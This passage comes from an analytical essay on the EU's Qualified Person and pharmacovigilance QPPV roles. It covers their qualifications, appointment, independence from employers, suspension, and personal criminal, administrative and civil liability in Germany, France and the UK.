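A large company might receive 12,000 reports a year, or 50 on each of 240 working days. If the QPPV spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take more than eight hours a day. Even if the company sent 99% of its reports on time, 120 would be late each year. The law can't sensibly require the QPPV to guarantee that every report is correct and on time, and Article 104 doesn't require it.

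A better guide to the QPPV's responsibility is what they could have known and changed. Suppose a sales representative forgets to forward an email about the woman with jaundice. If the company trains its representatives every year and finds the email in a monthly check of their correspondence against the safety database, the system has worked, though late. If nobody told the representatives to forward such emails, the system is at fault, and the QPPV should have noticed. The master file template from the industry association Pharma Deutschland reflects this. Under it, the QPPV oversees procedures, contracts, training, audit reports and figures on the quality and timeliness of reports. The QPPV should also know whether the company has validated its database, and what went wrong during validation.

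The QPPV keeps this responsibility even when delegating work. Module I lets the QPPV delegate specific tasks to trained people, under supervision and with a written record, but the QPPV must keep an overview of the whole system and of every product's safety.

The QP also relies on other people's work, but each of the QP's decisions concerns one batch at one time. The batch certificate has a name and a date on it, so an investigator can ask what the QP knew that day. A QPPV's failure is often an omission with no clear date. Reports may go unassessed in a department for years, as inspectors found at Roche in 2012, and no single document shows when the QPPV should have discovered them. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because once a drug is known to damage the liver, the first five reports look like an obvious warning, even though they arrived among thousands of others, most of which revealed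 no new risk.

The QPPV also has less power than the QP, who can stop a batch by refusing to certify it. The QPPV has no comparable signature to withhold. Training slides from the Drug Information Association, written for the older rules, warn that "responsibility without power is mere liability". The implementing regulation requires the company to give the QPPV "sufficient authority to influence" the system, which is less than control over it.

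The guidance is meant to close this gap by giving the QPPV rights to information and a say in decisions. According to NAMMD, the QPPV should be able to obtain any information they consider relevant, change the system, and trigger an audit. Managers should tell them about audit results and planned corrections. If the company wants to buy another firm's medicine, it should notify the QPPV early in the negotiations, and the QPPV should have the authority to request changes to the contract's terms on safety data. This last right is useful because a company that buys a medicine without its old safety reports may be unable to recognise a pattern that began before the sale.

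The QPPV's responsibility is harder to define when the problem is a lack of money. The same guidance makes managers, rather than the QPPV, responsible for providing adequate resources. Article 104 places the duty to operate the system on the company, and Article 102 requires member states to penalise the company if it fails in its obligations. National law determines whether the QPPV can also be penalised. So if the QPPV asks for ten more people to clear a backlog and the board agrees to two, the company is clearly answerable for the shortage. The QPPV can put the warning in writing, press for an audit or tell the authorities, but Article 104 does not specify which of these steps would be enough to fulfil the QPPV's own duty.

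## How are qualified persons appointed, protected and removed?

EU law decides who is eligible to be a QP or QPPV, but the company picks the person, pays them and, within the limits of employment law, can replace them. Either can end up in dispute with the company, for example when a QPPV asks for ten more staff and gets two, or when a QP refuses to certify a batch worth a million euros. The value of both posts therefore depends partly on what stops a company from choosing someone weak or removing someone who challenges it.

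### Who can hold the posts

EU law sets very detailed educational requirements for QPs but almost none for QPPVs. The table compares the current conditions for QPs, as Renger and Schmidt summarise them, with those in the Council of the European Union's February 2026 compromise text and with the rules for QPPVs in the directive and its implementing regulation.

| | QP, current rules | QP, compromise text | QPPV |
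|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Usually four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology | The same, plus biomedical engineering, biotechnology and chemical engineering | None specified |
| Core subjects | Twelve, from physics to toxicology | Eleven | None specified |
| Practice | Two years at an authorised manufacturer, in analysing and testing medicines | Two years full time, or the equivalent part time, at an authorised manufacturer | No minimum period, but "adequate" theoretical and practical knowledge |
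| Reduction for a longer degree | To one year after a five-year course, six months after a six-year course | By one year after a course of at least five years, if the authority agrees | Not applicable |
| If something is missing | Extra study, which the national authority assesses | Proof of adequate knowledge of the subjects | A medically trained person must assist a QPPV who is not a doctor |

Under the current rules, a QP needs at least about six years of study and practice, whatever the length of their degree. Britain kept these conditions when it left the EU. *Schedule 7 Qualified persons*, part of the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012, also lets the regulator accept someone with a different degree who can prove they know the core subjects.

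The compromise text changes the practical experience requirement more than the syllabus. The current rules require two years of laboratory experience analysing medicines and checking their quality. The new rules require knowledge of manufacture, testing, supply chains, GMP, quality systems and the regulatory file behind each medicine. That knowledge suits the job, which consists largely of judging other people's systems.

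The trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* criticises the new annex on qualifications for bringing no "real relief". That is fair of the syllabus, which loses only pharmacognosy, the study of medicines from natural sources, but the extra degrees should widen the pool of candidates a little.

Article 152 of the compromise text also requires the QP's practical experience to suit the types of product they will certify. Annex 16 already expects something similar, but the new article makes it a legal duty for both the company and the QP, so a QP who takes on products without that experience would be personally at fault.

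Nobody had trained for the post when the Community created it in 1975, so the formal qualifications were phased in and experience could substitute for them at first. The transitional rules, which are still in the British schedule, let people already doing the job continue. They also let science graduates who had begun their degrees before 21 May 1975 qualify through at least two years of supervising production, analysing active substances or testing products under a QP.

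The EU has only ever described the qualifications a QPPV needs in general terms. One reason may be that the work draws on medicine, statistics and management, and few people have a degree in all three. According to the regulatory consultancy Artixio, the company should train a new QPPV in its own pharmacovigilance system before they start, and give them further training on particular medicines.

Israel has a stricter rule. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the QPPV must be a pharmacist or physician with an Israeli licence and at least two years of professional practice, although a practical engineer may do the job for medical gases. That guarantees some medical or pharmaceutical training, but the two years need not include any pharmacovigilance.

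### What "recognised by the regulator" can mean

To have a QPPV recognised in the EU, a company does little more than notify the authorities. It gives them the QPPV's contact details, country of residence and place of operation, according to the consultancy DDReg Pharma. EU law does not require an official to interview or approve the person before the appointment. Inspectors can later ask whether the QPPV understands the system, but the person may have been in charge of it for years by then. In Israel, by contrast, the health ministry has to approve the QPPV.

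A QP gets more scrutiny because the appointment is part of the company's application for a manufacturing authorisation. The Council of the European Union's text requires an applicant to prove that it has at least one QP. The authority inspects to check the application and has 90 days to decide. It can ask for more information about the QP, which pauses the 90 days until it receives an answer, so doubts about the QP's qualifications can delay the whole factory's authorisation.

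Each member state decides whether its authority checks a QP closely. Under the same text, the authority "may" set up a procedure to verify that a QP meets the conditions. Renger and Schmidt report that every QP needs registration or approval by the authority, depending on the country. Registration might only involve adding a name to a list, whereas an authority with the power to approve a QP can also refuse.

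In the UK, the Royal Society of Chemistry (RSC), the Royal Pharmaceutical Society and the Society of Biology assess their members' eligibility to be QPs on behalf of the medicines regulator, the MHRA, and its veterinary counterpart, according to *The RSC Register of Eligible Qualified Persons*. Renger and Schmidt write that the three bodies train candidates from a joint study guide. An assessor who has worked as a QP can probably judge whether a candidate would spot a badly mixed batch, which a degree certificate cannot show.

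The chemists' register lists people who are eligible to be QPs, whether or not a company has appointed them. It marks those who qualify only for certain products, such as herbal medicines or medicines for clinical trials. Members pay £55 a year to stay on it. Each year they can choose to submit a summary of their training for review, and the register shows the year of their last successful review. A person listed without a review year once met the conditions but has not had a successful review under the scheme, though they may still be up to date.

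The Council of the European Union's text also requires a manufacturer to notify the authority before changing the details in its application, which include those about the QP. The authority normally has 30 days to decide on a change, or 90 in exceptional cases. If a QP is replaced unexpectedly, the company must tell the authority immediately. An abrupt departure may signal a dispute over a batch, so this notice could prompt an inspector to call the former QP. But the text does not require the company to explain why the QP left.

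### Independent judgement inside a company

Article 51 of the current directive makes the QP responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship with the holder of the manufacturing authorisation". The reform keeps the phrase in gender-neutral form. Because the QP's legal duty exists alongside the employment contract, a manager's order does not excuse a QP who certifies a bad batch. The duty also does not stop the manager from deciding the QP's salary, promotion or dismissal, so the phrase does not guarantee independence, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

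Under Article 151 of the compromise text, someone who holds a manufacturing authorisation in their own name can act as their own QP if they meet the conditions. This makes sense for a very small business, but it suggests that legislators did not consider the QP's independence essential.

Companies can also largely choose whom the QP reports to. Renger and Schmidt write that a QP may head quality control or quality assurance, report to the head of either, or report directly to senior management. Even the head of manufacturing can be the QP, although that person's success may depend on how many batches leave the factory. The heads of production and quality control, however, must be independent of each other. In Renger and Schmidt's experience of inspections, they are independent enough if they run separate departments under the same site director.

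Suppose a site director's bonus depends on fourth-quarter deliveries. Production and quality control are properly separate, and the QP reports to the head of quality control, who reports to the director. If the QP refuses to certify a large batch on 20 December, the director may lose money. This arrangement breaks none of the rules that Renger and Schmidt describe. Whether the QP keeps refusing depends on both people's characters and on how easily the QP could find another job.

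Some companies with many sites run complaints, recalls and audits from headquarters, so the QP at a European factory may depend on decisions made in another country. Renger and Schmidt warn companies to check such arrangements against European and national law, especially when they move responsibilities to the United States.

The law requires the company to enable the QP to do the job. Under the reform, this can mean providing "all the necessary resources", which more clearly includes staff and time than the current directive's reference to facilities. A regulator could use the provision against a company that gives one QP an impossible workload, without having to prove that a bad batch was released.

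QPs and QPPVs can also use the EU's general 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of medicines law. It bans dismissal and other retaliation against people who report a breach on reasonable grounds, and an employer who punishes them afterwards has to prove that it had another reason. This helps a QP who goes to the regulator, but it may not help one who only refuses to certify a batch, because a refusal is not obviously a report. A QP who never contacts the authority, and whose career then stalls for no recorded reason, would struggle to prove retaliation.

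A company can also ignore the QP. *Batch Release without a QP* reports that in 2018 Spanish inspectors recorded that a manufacturer had released batches for several months without QP certification. The case shows that a missing signature stops a batch only if warehouse staff wait for it, and that it can take an inspection to discover that they didn't. It doesn't show that anyone overruled a QP, since the post may have been vacant.

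### QPs who work for several clients

Some companies use contract QPs rather than employees. Contract QPs have the same duties and need the same registration or approval. Renger and Schmidt advise a detailed agreement setting out who does what. A QP may delegate certification only to another QP, so a small factory with one QP on staff has reason to hire a contractor to cover holidays and illness.

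It is unclear whether contract QPs are more independent than employed ones. A contract QP with five clients of equal size who loses one after refusing to certify a batch loses 20% of their income. An employee in the same dispute could lose all of theirs, though employment law gives them some protection against dismissal. A contract QP with only one client could also lose everything they earn, but without that protection, because the client can often end the arrangement by not renewing it.

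A company that finds its contract QP too strict may also look for a more lenient one, and the regulator would see only a routine change in the named QP. The new QP would have to meet the same formal conditions, but these cover education and experience, not willingness to refuse to certify a batch.

Contractors may also know less about each factory. A QP who visits one day a week may not hear staff mention that a mixer keeps cutting out. Contractors therefore depend more on written records, which are least reliable when staff have something to hide. But a contractor who sees five factories can tell when one has unusually poor records.

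The Royal Society of Chemistry recommends that all consultants take out professional indemnity insurance, and leaves other QPs to consider whether they need it. This suggests that consultants are more exposed to claims, or at least less likely to have an employer who will pay for any claims against them.

### The French pharmacist in management

France gives the post much more power. Its version of the QP, the *pharmacien responsable*, must be a pharmacist and, according to Renger and Schmidt, a member of the board. They add that this person delegates the work to the quality organisation. Under article R.5124-36 of the French public health code, the *pharmacien responsable* organises and supervises all the company's pharmaceutical operations, including manufacture, advertising, pharmacovigilance and recalls.

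The same article requires the *pharmacien responsable* to tell the company's other managers about any obstacle to doing the job. If the *pharmacien responsable* disagrees with one of the company's management or supervisory bodies about how to apply public health rules, they must inform the head of ANSM, the French medicines agency.

Suppose a certified batch turns out to have a doubtful seal, and the other directors want another week of tests before they recall it. An ordinary QP has already signed for the batch and can no longer block it by refusing to sign. They could contact the authority, but Article 51 does not require them to do so merely because the directors disagree with them. The *pharmacien responsable* must report the disagreement, even if the directors may be right about the seal.

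Because the pharmacist has to report, doing so is less hostile than it would be if reporting were optional. The other directors also know in advance that overruling the pharmacist will bring in the regulator, so they have a reason to settle the matter sensibly. It is therefore difficult to judge the rule by the number of reports to ANSM, because few reports might mean that directors usually give way or that pharmacists usually do.

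A seat in management also has a drawback, because a director shares responsibility for the company's results and works every day with the people they may have to report. The duty to report also depends on the pharmacist admitting that there is a disagreement, and a pharmacist who has come to see things as the other directors do will have none to report.

### The compliance officer for medical devices

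EU medical device law contains the explicit protection that EU medicines law lacks. Article 15 of Regulation 2017/745 requires makers of devices such as pacemakers and hip implants to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This officer must ensure that the company checks its devices properly before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices in use and reports serious incidents. The role combines parts of the QP's and QPPV's jobs, but the officer does not have to certify each batch.

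The entry requirements are less demanding than the QP's. The officer needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus one year of experience in regulation or quality management for devices. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. Larger manufacturers must have the officer within their own organisation, while micro and small enterprises may use someone from outside.

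Under Article 15(5), the officer must suffer "no disadvantage" within the manufacturer's organisation for properly fulfilling their duties, whether or not they are an employee. A company that demotes its officer for reporting a faulty pacemaker therefore breaks EU law directly, and the officer doesn't have to show that whistleblower rules cover the case.

The protection covers only "proper" fulfilment of the duties, so a company that wants to remove its officer will probably argue that they did the job badly. The paragraph does not specify a remedy, reverse the burden of proof or set out whom the officer reports to. EU data protection law is stricter about reporting. A data protection officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer may not instruct them on how to do their tasks.

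The device post may soon become easier to fill. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including by removing the detailed qualifications for the officer and relaxing the requirement that an outside officer be permanently and continuously at a small firm's disposal. This would help small firms recruit, but it could also leave them with an officer who has less expertise and less time. The ban on disadvantaging the officer would not make up for the lost expertise or time.

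### Evidence of pressure

There seems to be no good published survey, with a clear sample and a direct question, on how often managers pressure QPs to certify a batch, or on whether QPPVs have the authority the rules require. Anecdotes are a poor substitute, because a QP who gave in to pressure has little reason to talk about it.

The QPs' professional association surveys its members, mostly on technical subjects. *European QP Association Developments September through December 2025* mentions one survey on audit trails (electronic logs of who changed which record) and another on the specification files for trial medicines.

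The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* comes closer. It concerns factories that have failed an inspection but make a critical medicine that would run short if their batches stopped. A QP in this situation may well feel pressure to certify from patients' needs and perhaps from the authorities, as well as from the company's sales department, so questions about commercial pressure alone would miss part of it.

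The Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) asked marketing authorisation holders how many different QPPVs they had had between January 2020 and December 2022. According to its *Risk assessment questionnaire*, 61% had one QPPV or no change, 28% had two, and 11% had more than two. If every company in the last group had exactly three, average turnover would be 0.28 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.5 changes per company in three years, or one every six years. The true rate is somewhat higher, because some of those companies may have had four or more.

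For most companies that is fairly stable, but the 11% are a concern. A QPPV needs time to learn a system that may cover dozens of products, and a company on its third QPPV in three years has probably had long periods with someone new in charge. The reasons people left are not clear from the figures. Some will have retired or found better jobs, and a new owner can replace a QPPV who was doing well. Low turnover does not prove independence either, since a QPPV who never objects to anything may keep the job for decades.

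A useful survey would draw a random sample from the regulators' lists instead of relying on volunteers. It could ask QPs how many batches they had refused in the past year, whether anyone had asked them to reconsider, and what happened next. Comparing employees with contractors, and France with its neighbours, would show whether the legal differences matter in practice.

### Suspension

Article 52 of the current directive requires member states to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. In Britain, for example, the Royal Society of Chemistry can expel a member for serious misconduct, and would then remove them from its register. Fines, prosecution and claims for damages are separate from these measures.

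Member states may also allow a QP to be temporarily suspended as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings begin, before anyone has established that the QP did something wrong. Without suspension, if an investigation takes 100 working days and the QP certifies two batches a day, 200 more batches will reach patients on a signature that the regulator no longer trusts. But a suspended QP may lose their income for those 100 days and then turn out to be innocent. Article 52 sets no maximum length for a suspension and does not mention compensation, so the QP's protection depends on national law.

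Article 154 of the Council of the European Union's text keeps these rules and adds that a suspension "applies to all manufacturing authorisations concerned". This most naturally means that a suspended QP must stop certifying under every manufacturing authorisation they serve. "Concerned" could also mean only the authorisations involved in the alleged failure, but then the sentence would add very little.

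Little changes for an employee at one factory, but if a contract QP has five clients, a case that starts at one factory would stop their work at all five. Even if the other four clients had done nothing wrong, any of them without a second QP could not release any batches until it found one, and would be in breach of the duty to have a QP at all times. A careful client will want to know how many other companies its contract QP serves, and will keep a substitute ready.

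The addition addresses the problem that a QP suspended at only one site could carry on working at others. A QP who signs certificates for one client without reading the records probably does the same for others. The added sentence does not specify whether a suspension in Spain would bind the authorities in Portugal if the QP worked in both countries. The text requires authorities in different states to cooperate on suspensions in decentralised manufacturing, but has no such requirement for an ordinary QP with clients in two countries.

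Article 52 does not apply to QPPVs, so a regulator cannot suspend one directly unless national law allows it. A regulator that has lost confidence in a QPPV can inspect the pharmacovigilance system, demand corrections and penalise the company, which will often respond by appointing someone else.

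## What does personal legal responsibility mean when something goes wrong?

People in the industry often describe QPs as "personally liable" for the batches they certify. *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* makes the same claim, but its European references are to EU directives and guidance, which do not set a penalty for a QP.

The 2001 directive makes the QP and QPPV responsible for their tasks but leaves penalties to the member states. Article 118a requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but does not require states to penalise a QP or QPPV, so a state that punished only companies could probably comply.

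The reform seems to take the same approach. The Council of the EU's *Pharma package* (2025), an April working paper, contains a draft of the regulation that accompanies the new directive. The draft leaves national penalties to member states but lets the Commission fine companies with EU-wide marketing authorisations for breaches that include failing to run a proper pharmacovigilance system. Fines are limited to 5% of the company's annual EU turnover. The Commission may also fine other companies in the same group if they had decisive influence over the authorisation holder or could have dealt with the failure. This extension covers only "legal entities", so it excludes the QPPV. The final wording may differ from the draft.

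Whether a qualified person is liable therefore depends on national law, and on what kind of liability is meant.

### Four kinds of consequence

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What they usually have to prove | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A court, after a prosecution | That the person committed a defined offence, normally through intent or negligence | Fine or prison |
| Administrative | The medicines regulator or another public authority | A breach of the rules, or unfitness for the post | Fine, suspension or ban from the post |
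| Professional | A professional body or its disciplinary court | Misconduct by someone who belongs to the profession | Warning, suspension or expulsion |
| Civil | A court, on a claim by a patient, a customer or the employer | A duty, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused | Compensation |

Suppose a QP certified the badly mixed batch of blood-pressure tablets instead of refusing it. The regulator could act on the factory's records alone. A professional body would ask whether a competent QP would have certified it.

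A patient who fainted and broke a hip would find it much harder to win damages from the QP. They would have to show that their tablet came from this batch, that it was too strong, and that the excess made them faint. The best evidence would be the tablet itself, which can't be tested now that they have swallowed it.

A prosecutor would need to establish what the QP knew. A QP who read the mixer's log and signed anyway is in serious legal trouble. One who never asked for the log may have been negligent, and one who received a forged log from the supervisor has probably committed no offence.

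Anyone can be prosecuted for manslaughter or negligent injury, so a QP can in principle go to prison for a fatal batch even where medicines law contains no offence aimed at QPs. The same is true of the mechanic who repaired the mixer. Whether being a QP adds any liability depends on national medicines laws.

### Germany

Section 19 of Germany's Medicinal Products Act makes the QP responsible for each batch, much as the directive does. Section 63a requires companies to appoint a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, roughly the German counterpart of the QPPV. This person runs the pharmacovigilance system, assesses reports, coordinates the response and is responsible for the notifications the company must send to the authorities. In an international group, the EU-wide QPPV may be a different person.

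Most of the penalties in Sections 95 to 97 are for specific acts, whatever post the person holds. Under Section 95, "any person" who markets an unsafe medicine in breach of Section 5 faces up to three years in prison or a fine, according to the English text in LawEuro's *Penal provisions and provisions on administrative fines. Medicinal Products Act* (2021). A medicine is unsafe if there is good reason to suspect that it does more harm than is acceptable by the standards of medical science. Section 95 also covers medicines whose quality is appreciably reduced because someone departed from recognised pharmaceutical rules. The maximum prison term for negligence is one year.

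Section 95 doesn't require an injured patient, so it is easier to use than the law of manslaughter. A QP may not "market" the batch, since the company sells it. But the company can't lawfully do so without the QP's certification, so a prosecutor could treat a QP who knowingly certified a bad batch as an offender or an accomplice.

Section 96 provides for up to a year in prison for other offences, such as making medicines without an authorisation. Under section 97, an authority can impose a fine of up to €25,000 for lesser breaches. A company commits such a breach if it fails to appoint a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, as does a person who works in that role without the required qualifications. Ordinances made under the Act can also set fines for breaching more detailed duties.

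Statutory responsibility matters most when someone fails to act. Under Section 8 of the German Act on Regulatory Offences, failing to prevent a result is an offence only for someone "legally responsible for averting the result" (juris translation). The German Criminal Code has a similar rule. So a warehouse worker who notices unread safety reports piling up and says nothing is unlikely to commit an offence. A *Stufenplanbeauftragter* who did the same might commit one, because dealing with those reports is their statutory duty. A prosecutor would still have to identify an offence that covers the result, and show that the person could have prevented it and was at fault for not doing so.

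Two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice show how far personal criminal liability can extend, although neither concerned medicines. In 1990 the court largely upheld the convictions of managers who had kept a leather spray on sale after customers reported lung problems. In 2009 it upheld the conviction of the head of internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company, who knew the company was overcharging residents and did not intervene. The judges added that compliance officers will normally have a duty under criminal law to prevent offences connected with the company's business. That remark was not needed to decide the case, but a lawyer advising a QPPV would have to take it seriously.

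A conviction could also end a career, because the Act requires the person to be reliable, and a recent conviction for a medicines offence would be hard to reconcile with that. HLfGP's *Merkblatt Stufenplanbeauftragter* (2024), a leaflet from the health authority in the state of Hesse, indicates that the authority receives the candidate's certificate of criminal record, which it uses to check that they live in the EU.

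German criminal law punishes only human beings. Companies can face large fines under the law on regulatory offences, but a German prosecutor who wants a criminal conviction has to charge an individual.

### France

The claim that the post brings personal liability is closest to the truth in France. Article L.5124-2 of the public health code makes the *pharmacien responsable* personally responsible for compliance with the rules on their work, without affecting any joint liability of the company. This pharmacist supervises all the company's pharmaceutical operations, so they can't easily argue that another department was responsible for a problem.

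Personal responsibility does not automatically make someone guilty of a crime. If a patient dies, a French court must apply Article 121-3 of the criminal code, which since 2000 has protected people who contributed to harm only indirectly. The court can convict them only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A pharmacist who approved a poor cleaning procedure two years before a contaminated batch killed someone would usually count as an indirect contributor.

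This protection does not extend to companies. A court can convict a company of manslaughter for ordinary negligence by those who represent it, such as a pharmacist, even if the negligence was not serious enough to convict any of them.

An individual QP is more certain to be subject to professional discipline in France than elsewhere. Only a pharmacist can hold the post there, and pharmacists in industry must belong to the French order of pharmacists, whose disciplinary chamber can issue a warning or reprimand, or ban them from practice temporarily or permanently. In Germany, a pharmacist who works as a QP belongs to a professional chamber, but chemists who do the same job have no compulsory chamber. Whether a German QP can face professional discipline may therefore depend on what they studied at university.

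### The United Kingdom

Britain's rules on both posts came from the EU directive, and the country once made QPPVs personally liable under criminal law. *Offences, Penalties etc*, a schedule to the 1994 regulations on marketing authorisations, made it a crime for a QPPV to fail in any of three tasks: establishing and maintaining a system for collecting reports of suspected reactions, preparing reports on them for the regulator, and making sure that the company answered the regulator's questions fully and promptly. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. The wording did not require intent or provide a defence of reasonable care. If the QPPV was an employee, the employer was automatically guilty of the same offence.

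That offence no longer exists. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, as they stood in June 2024, place the duty to run a pharmacovigilance system on the company that holds the marketing authorisation. A company without a QPPV commits an offence punishable only by a fine, whereas the 1994 schedule allowed prison for this offence too. The regulations repeat the directive's description of the QPPV's responsibility, but none of the pharmacovigilance offences names the QPPV as the offender.

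The more natural reading of regulation 207 is that only someone on whom the regulations impose a duty can breach these provisions. A prosecutor might argue otherwise, because the offence applies to any "person" and the regulation says that a breach "includes" a failure by the authorisation holder, which doesn't strictly rule out failures by others. *Offences in relation to pharmacovigilance obligations under the Implementing Regulation* is clearer, because only "a holder" can commit its offences, which concern the more detailed rules on matters such as the master file and the reporting of reactions.

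It is unclear why Britain dropped the old offence. The Department of Health (Northern Ireland)'s *Medicines legislation* says Parts 4 to 8 of the 2012 regulations consolidated earlier rules with only minor and drafting amendments, but that description does not cover pharmacovigilance, which is in Part 11. One possible reason is that the EU had just replaced its list of the QPPV's tasks with a general responsibility for the system. Failure to do a specific task, such as answering a regulator's letter, is easier to define as a crime than responsibility for a system that worked badly.

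A QPPV can still commit an offence by giving the regulator false information. In Britain, under regulation 208, anyone who provides materially false or misleading information under a pharmacovigilance obligation can go to prison for up to two years. Suppose a company has 5,000 unread reports because the board refused to pay for more staff. A QPPV who admits this when the regulator asks has probably committed no offence under the pharmacovigilance rules, but one who says the staff have assessed every report may have committed a serious one.

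The British schedule on *Qualified persons* sets out the duties of a qualified person (QP) but no penalty for breaching them. The licensing offences apply to manufacturers that break their licence conditions. If a QP performs badly, the regulator can hear both sides and then notify the manufacturer that the person may no longer act as its QP. Most QPs are more likely to lose their role this way than to go to prison.

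Individuals can also be liable under more general rules. Under regulation 338 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, if a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of a director, secretary or similar officer, or because of that officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too. This covers a QP who sits on the board, but usually not one who reports to the head of quality control. A director who refuses a QPPV's request for more staff may therefore be at greater legal risk than the QPPV.

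The other rule, regulation 335 in its original 2012 version, allows a court to convict a person whose act or omission caused someone else's offence. It applies only to a short list of matters such as advertising, packaging and leaflets. Suppose the regulator has added a warning about liver damage to the leaflet for the blood-pressure tablet, and a QP certifies a batch with the old leaflet. The company may have committed an offence, and a prosecutor could charge the QP with it as well. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all due care and that the QP was at fault, but at least seven clear days before the hearing it has to tell the prosecutor who was to blame. The company therefore has a reason to blame its QP, at least for this kind of mistake.

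### Why the company stays liable

EU law does not let a company pass its own liability to a qualified person (QP). Article 25 of the 2001 directive provides that a marketing authorisation does not affect the civil and criminal liability of the manufacturer or the authorisation holder. The company decides how many people work in the safety department, when to replace old equipment and whether the QP has time to read the records. If appointing a QP protected the company from prosecution, the company would have a reason to choose someone obedient, give them too little help and let them take the blame.

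Patients also have little money to gain from suing the QP or QPPV. If 100 patients with liver damage each won €200,000, the total would be €20 million, which is 133 years' salary for a QPPV earning €150,000 a year. Patients usually have an easier claim against the company, because EU product liability law makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of negligence, while a claim against the QP would normally require proof of fault.

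Germany has gone further. Section 84 of its Medicinal Products Act makes the company that markets a medicine liable, regardless of fault, for death or serious injury if the medicine's harmful effects exceed what medical science considers acceptable or if the injury resulted from inadequate product information. The company must have insurance or a similar guarantee to cover such claims. The law does not require the QP or *Stufenplanbeauftragter* to do the same, which suggests that legislators did not expect them to compensate patients.

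### What an employer or insurer can pay

Employees who make an honest mistake are fairly well protected from civil claims. German labour courts generally do not make employees pay for damage caused by slight negligence. They divide the cost between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and usually make the employee pay most or all of it only for gross negligence or intent. If an outsider sues the employee directly, the employer has to cover its share under the same rules. In France, the full court of the Court of Cassation held in 2000 that an employee who stays within their assigned work is not liable to outsiders, although later decisions made exceptions for intentional crimes. A *pharmacien responsable* who is also a company director may instead come under the rules for directors, which are less settled.

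Contract QPs can't count on these protections. They need an indemnity clause in each client's contract, their own insurance, or both. Professional indemnity policies commonly cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a contract QP who retires in 2027 and cancels the policy may have no cover when a patient sues in 2030. An indemnity from a small client is worth little if the defective batch has bankrupted the client. In Hesse, the authority, HLfGP, requires a company with an external *Stufenplanbeauftragter* to submit the contract or confirm what is in it, so the authority can at least check what the two sides agreed.

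Insurance for directors and officers may help a *pharmacien responsable*, who is part of management. An ordinary QP should check whether the company's policy names them or their post, because a policy for directors does not automatically cover someone two levels below. Policies often pay for a lawyer during a criminal investigation, and even an innocent person may need one for years. Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and may reclaim the legal costs after a conviction.

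The rules on fines vary more between countries. British company law forbids a company to indemnify its directors against criminal fines or regulatory penalties. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1990 that paying another person's criminal fine does not amount to obstructing their punishment. A German employer may therefore be able to reimburse a QP's fine, although a promise made before the offence would probably be void. If employers do reimburse fines, a maximum of €25,000 does little to deter a QP whose company wants the batch released.

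A QP must serve any prison sentence or professional ban personally. Qualified persons may well fear a ban most, because it needs no proof of a crime and can end a career. An employer could promise to keep paying a banned QP's salary, but could not let them certify batches.

### Who has faced a sanction?

It is difficult to find out how often authorities act against individual QPs and QPPVs, because there appears to be no EU-wide public register of such cases. The EU's database of manufacturing inspections records failures by site, not by QP. German courts generally remove defendants' names from published judgments. If a regulator privately persuades a company to replace its QP, there may be no public record.

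Even detailed announcements may omit the relevant fact. In March 2024 a London court sentenced Kappin Ltd and one of its former directors for falsifying data about a liquid thyroid medicine, according to MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*. Both had pleaded guilty to two charges, one over false measurements of acidity and strength in the 2006 application for a marketing authorisation, and the other over false results in November 2011 from chromatography, a test that separates a medicine's ingredients. The director received concurrent sentences of eight and seven months, both suspended for 18 months. He and the company were each fined £50,000, and they had already paid a confiscation order of nearly £1.08 million, the company's profit from the crime.

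The director was the company's quality assurance manager when the investigation began in 2008. MHRA does not say whether he was also a QP, but the case isn't an example of a QP's liability either way, because the charges concerned data that the company gave the regulator, not the certification of a batch. Anyone who knowingly supplied those figures could have been charged, whatever their post.

It does show how much work a conviction can take. The sentence came sixteen years after the investigation began, and investigators had to analyse thousands of data files to prove the deception. MHRA found no evidence that patients had been harmed. Proving a crime would have been even harder if the dispute had been about whether a deviation was negligible rather than whether someone had invented the data.

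A French case shows how hard it can be to prove what a defendant should have known. Doctors and pharmacists stood trial in Paris in 2008 over growth hormone, extracted from human pituitary glands, that had infected more than 100 young patients with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The court acquitted the defendants in 2009, and an appeal court acquitted two of them again in 2011. Much of the argument was about how well they could have understood the risk in the early 1980s. The charges did not depend on anyone holding the post of *pharmacien responsable*.

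If cases against qualified persons really are rare, the reason may be that the threat of punishment works so well that QPs seldom sign for bad batches. Enforcement may instead be weak, because regulators lack investigators and courts want proof of what the QP knew. Or authorities may prefer to act against companies, which can pay larger fines and correct the cause.

Deterrence is a poor explanation for Britain's QPPVs. Running a system badly is no longer an offence for them, so the small number of prosecutions since 2012 can't show that they fear being prosecuted for it. Britain's change in the law and the Commission's draft power to fine companies are more consistent with a preference for corporate penalties. The evidence is more mixed for QPs, because they can face prison in Germany under Section 95 and regulators can remove them without going to court.

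Comparing countries could help separate these explanations. If authorities prefer to prosecute companies, there should be more criminal cases against QPs per factory in Germany, where a company cannot be convicted of a crime, than in Britain or France. If such cases are equally rare in all three, weak enforcement or effective deterrence becomes more plausible. Inspection records could then help distinguish between those two, because if deterrence works, inspectors should find few batches that a QP ought to have refused.

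## Does the requirement make medicines safer?

Nobody knows how much safer the two posts make medicines, because no published study seems to have separated their effect from that of the rules around them. The cleanest experiment would be to require a QP at a randomly chosen half of factories and compare the quality of their batches with that of batches from the other half. The EU can't do this because the law already applies to every factory in every member state.

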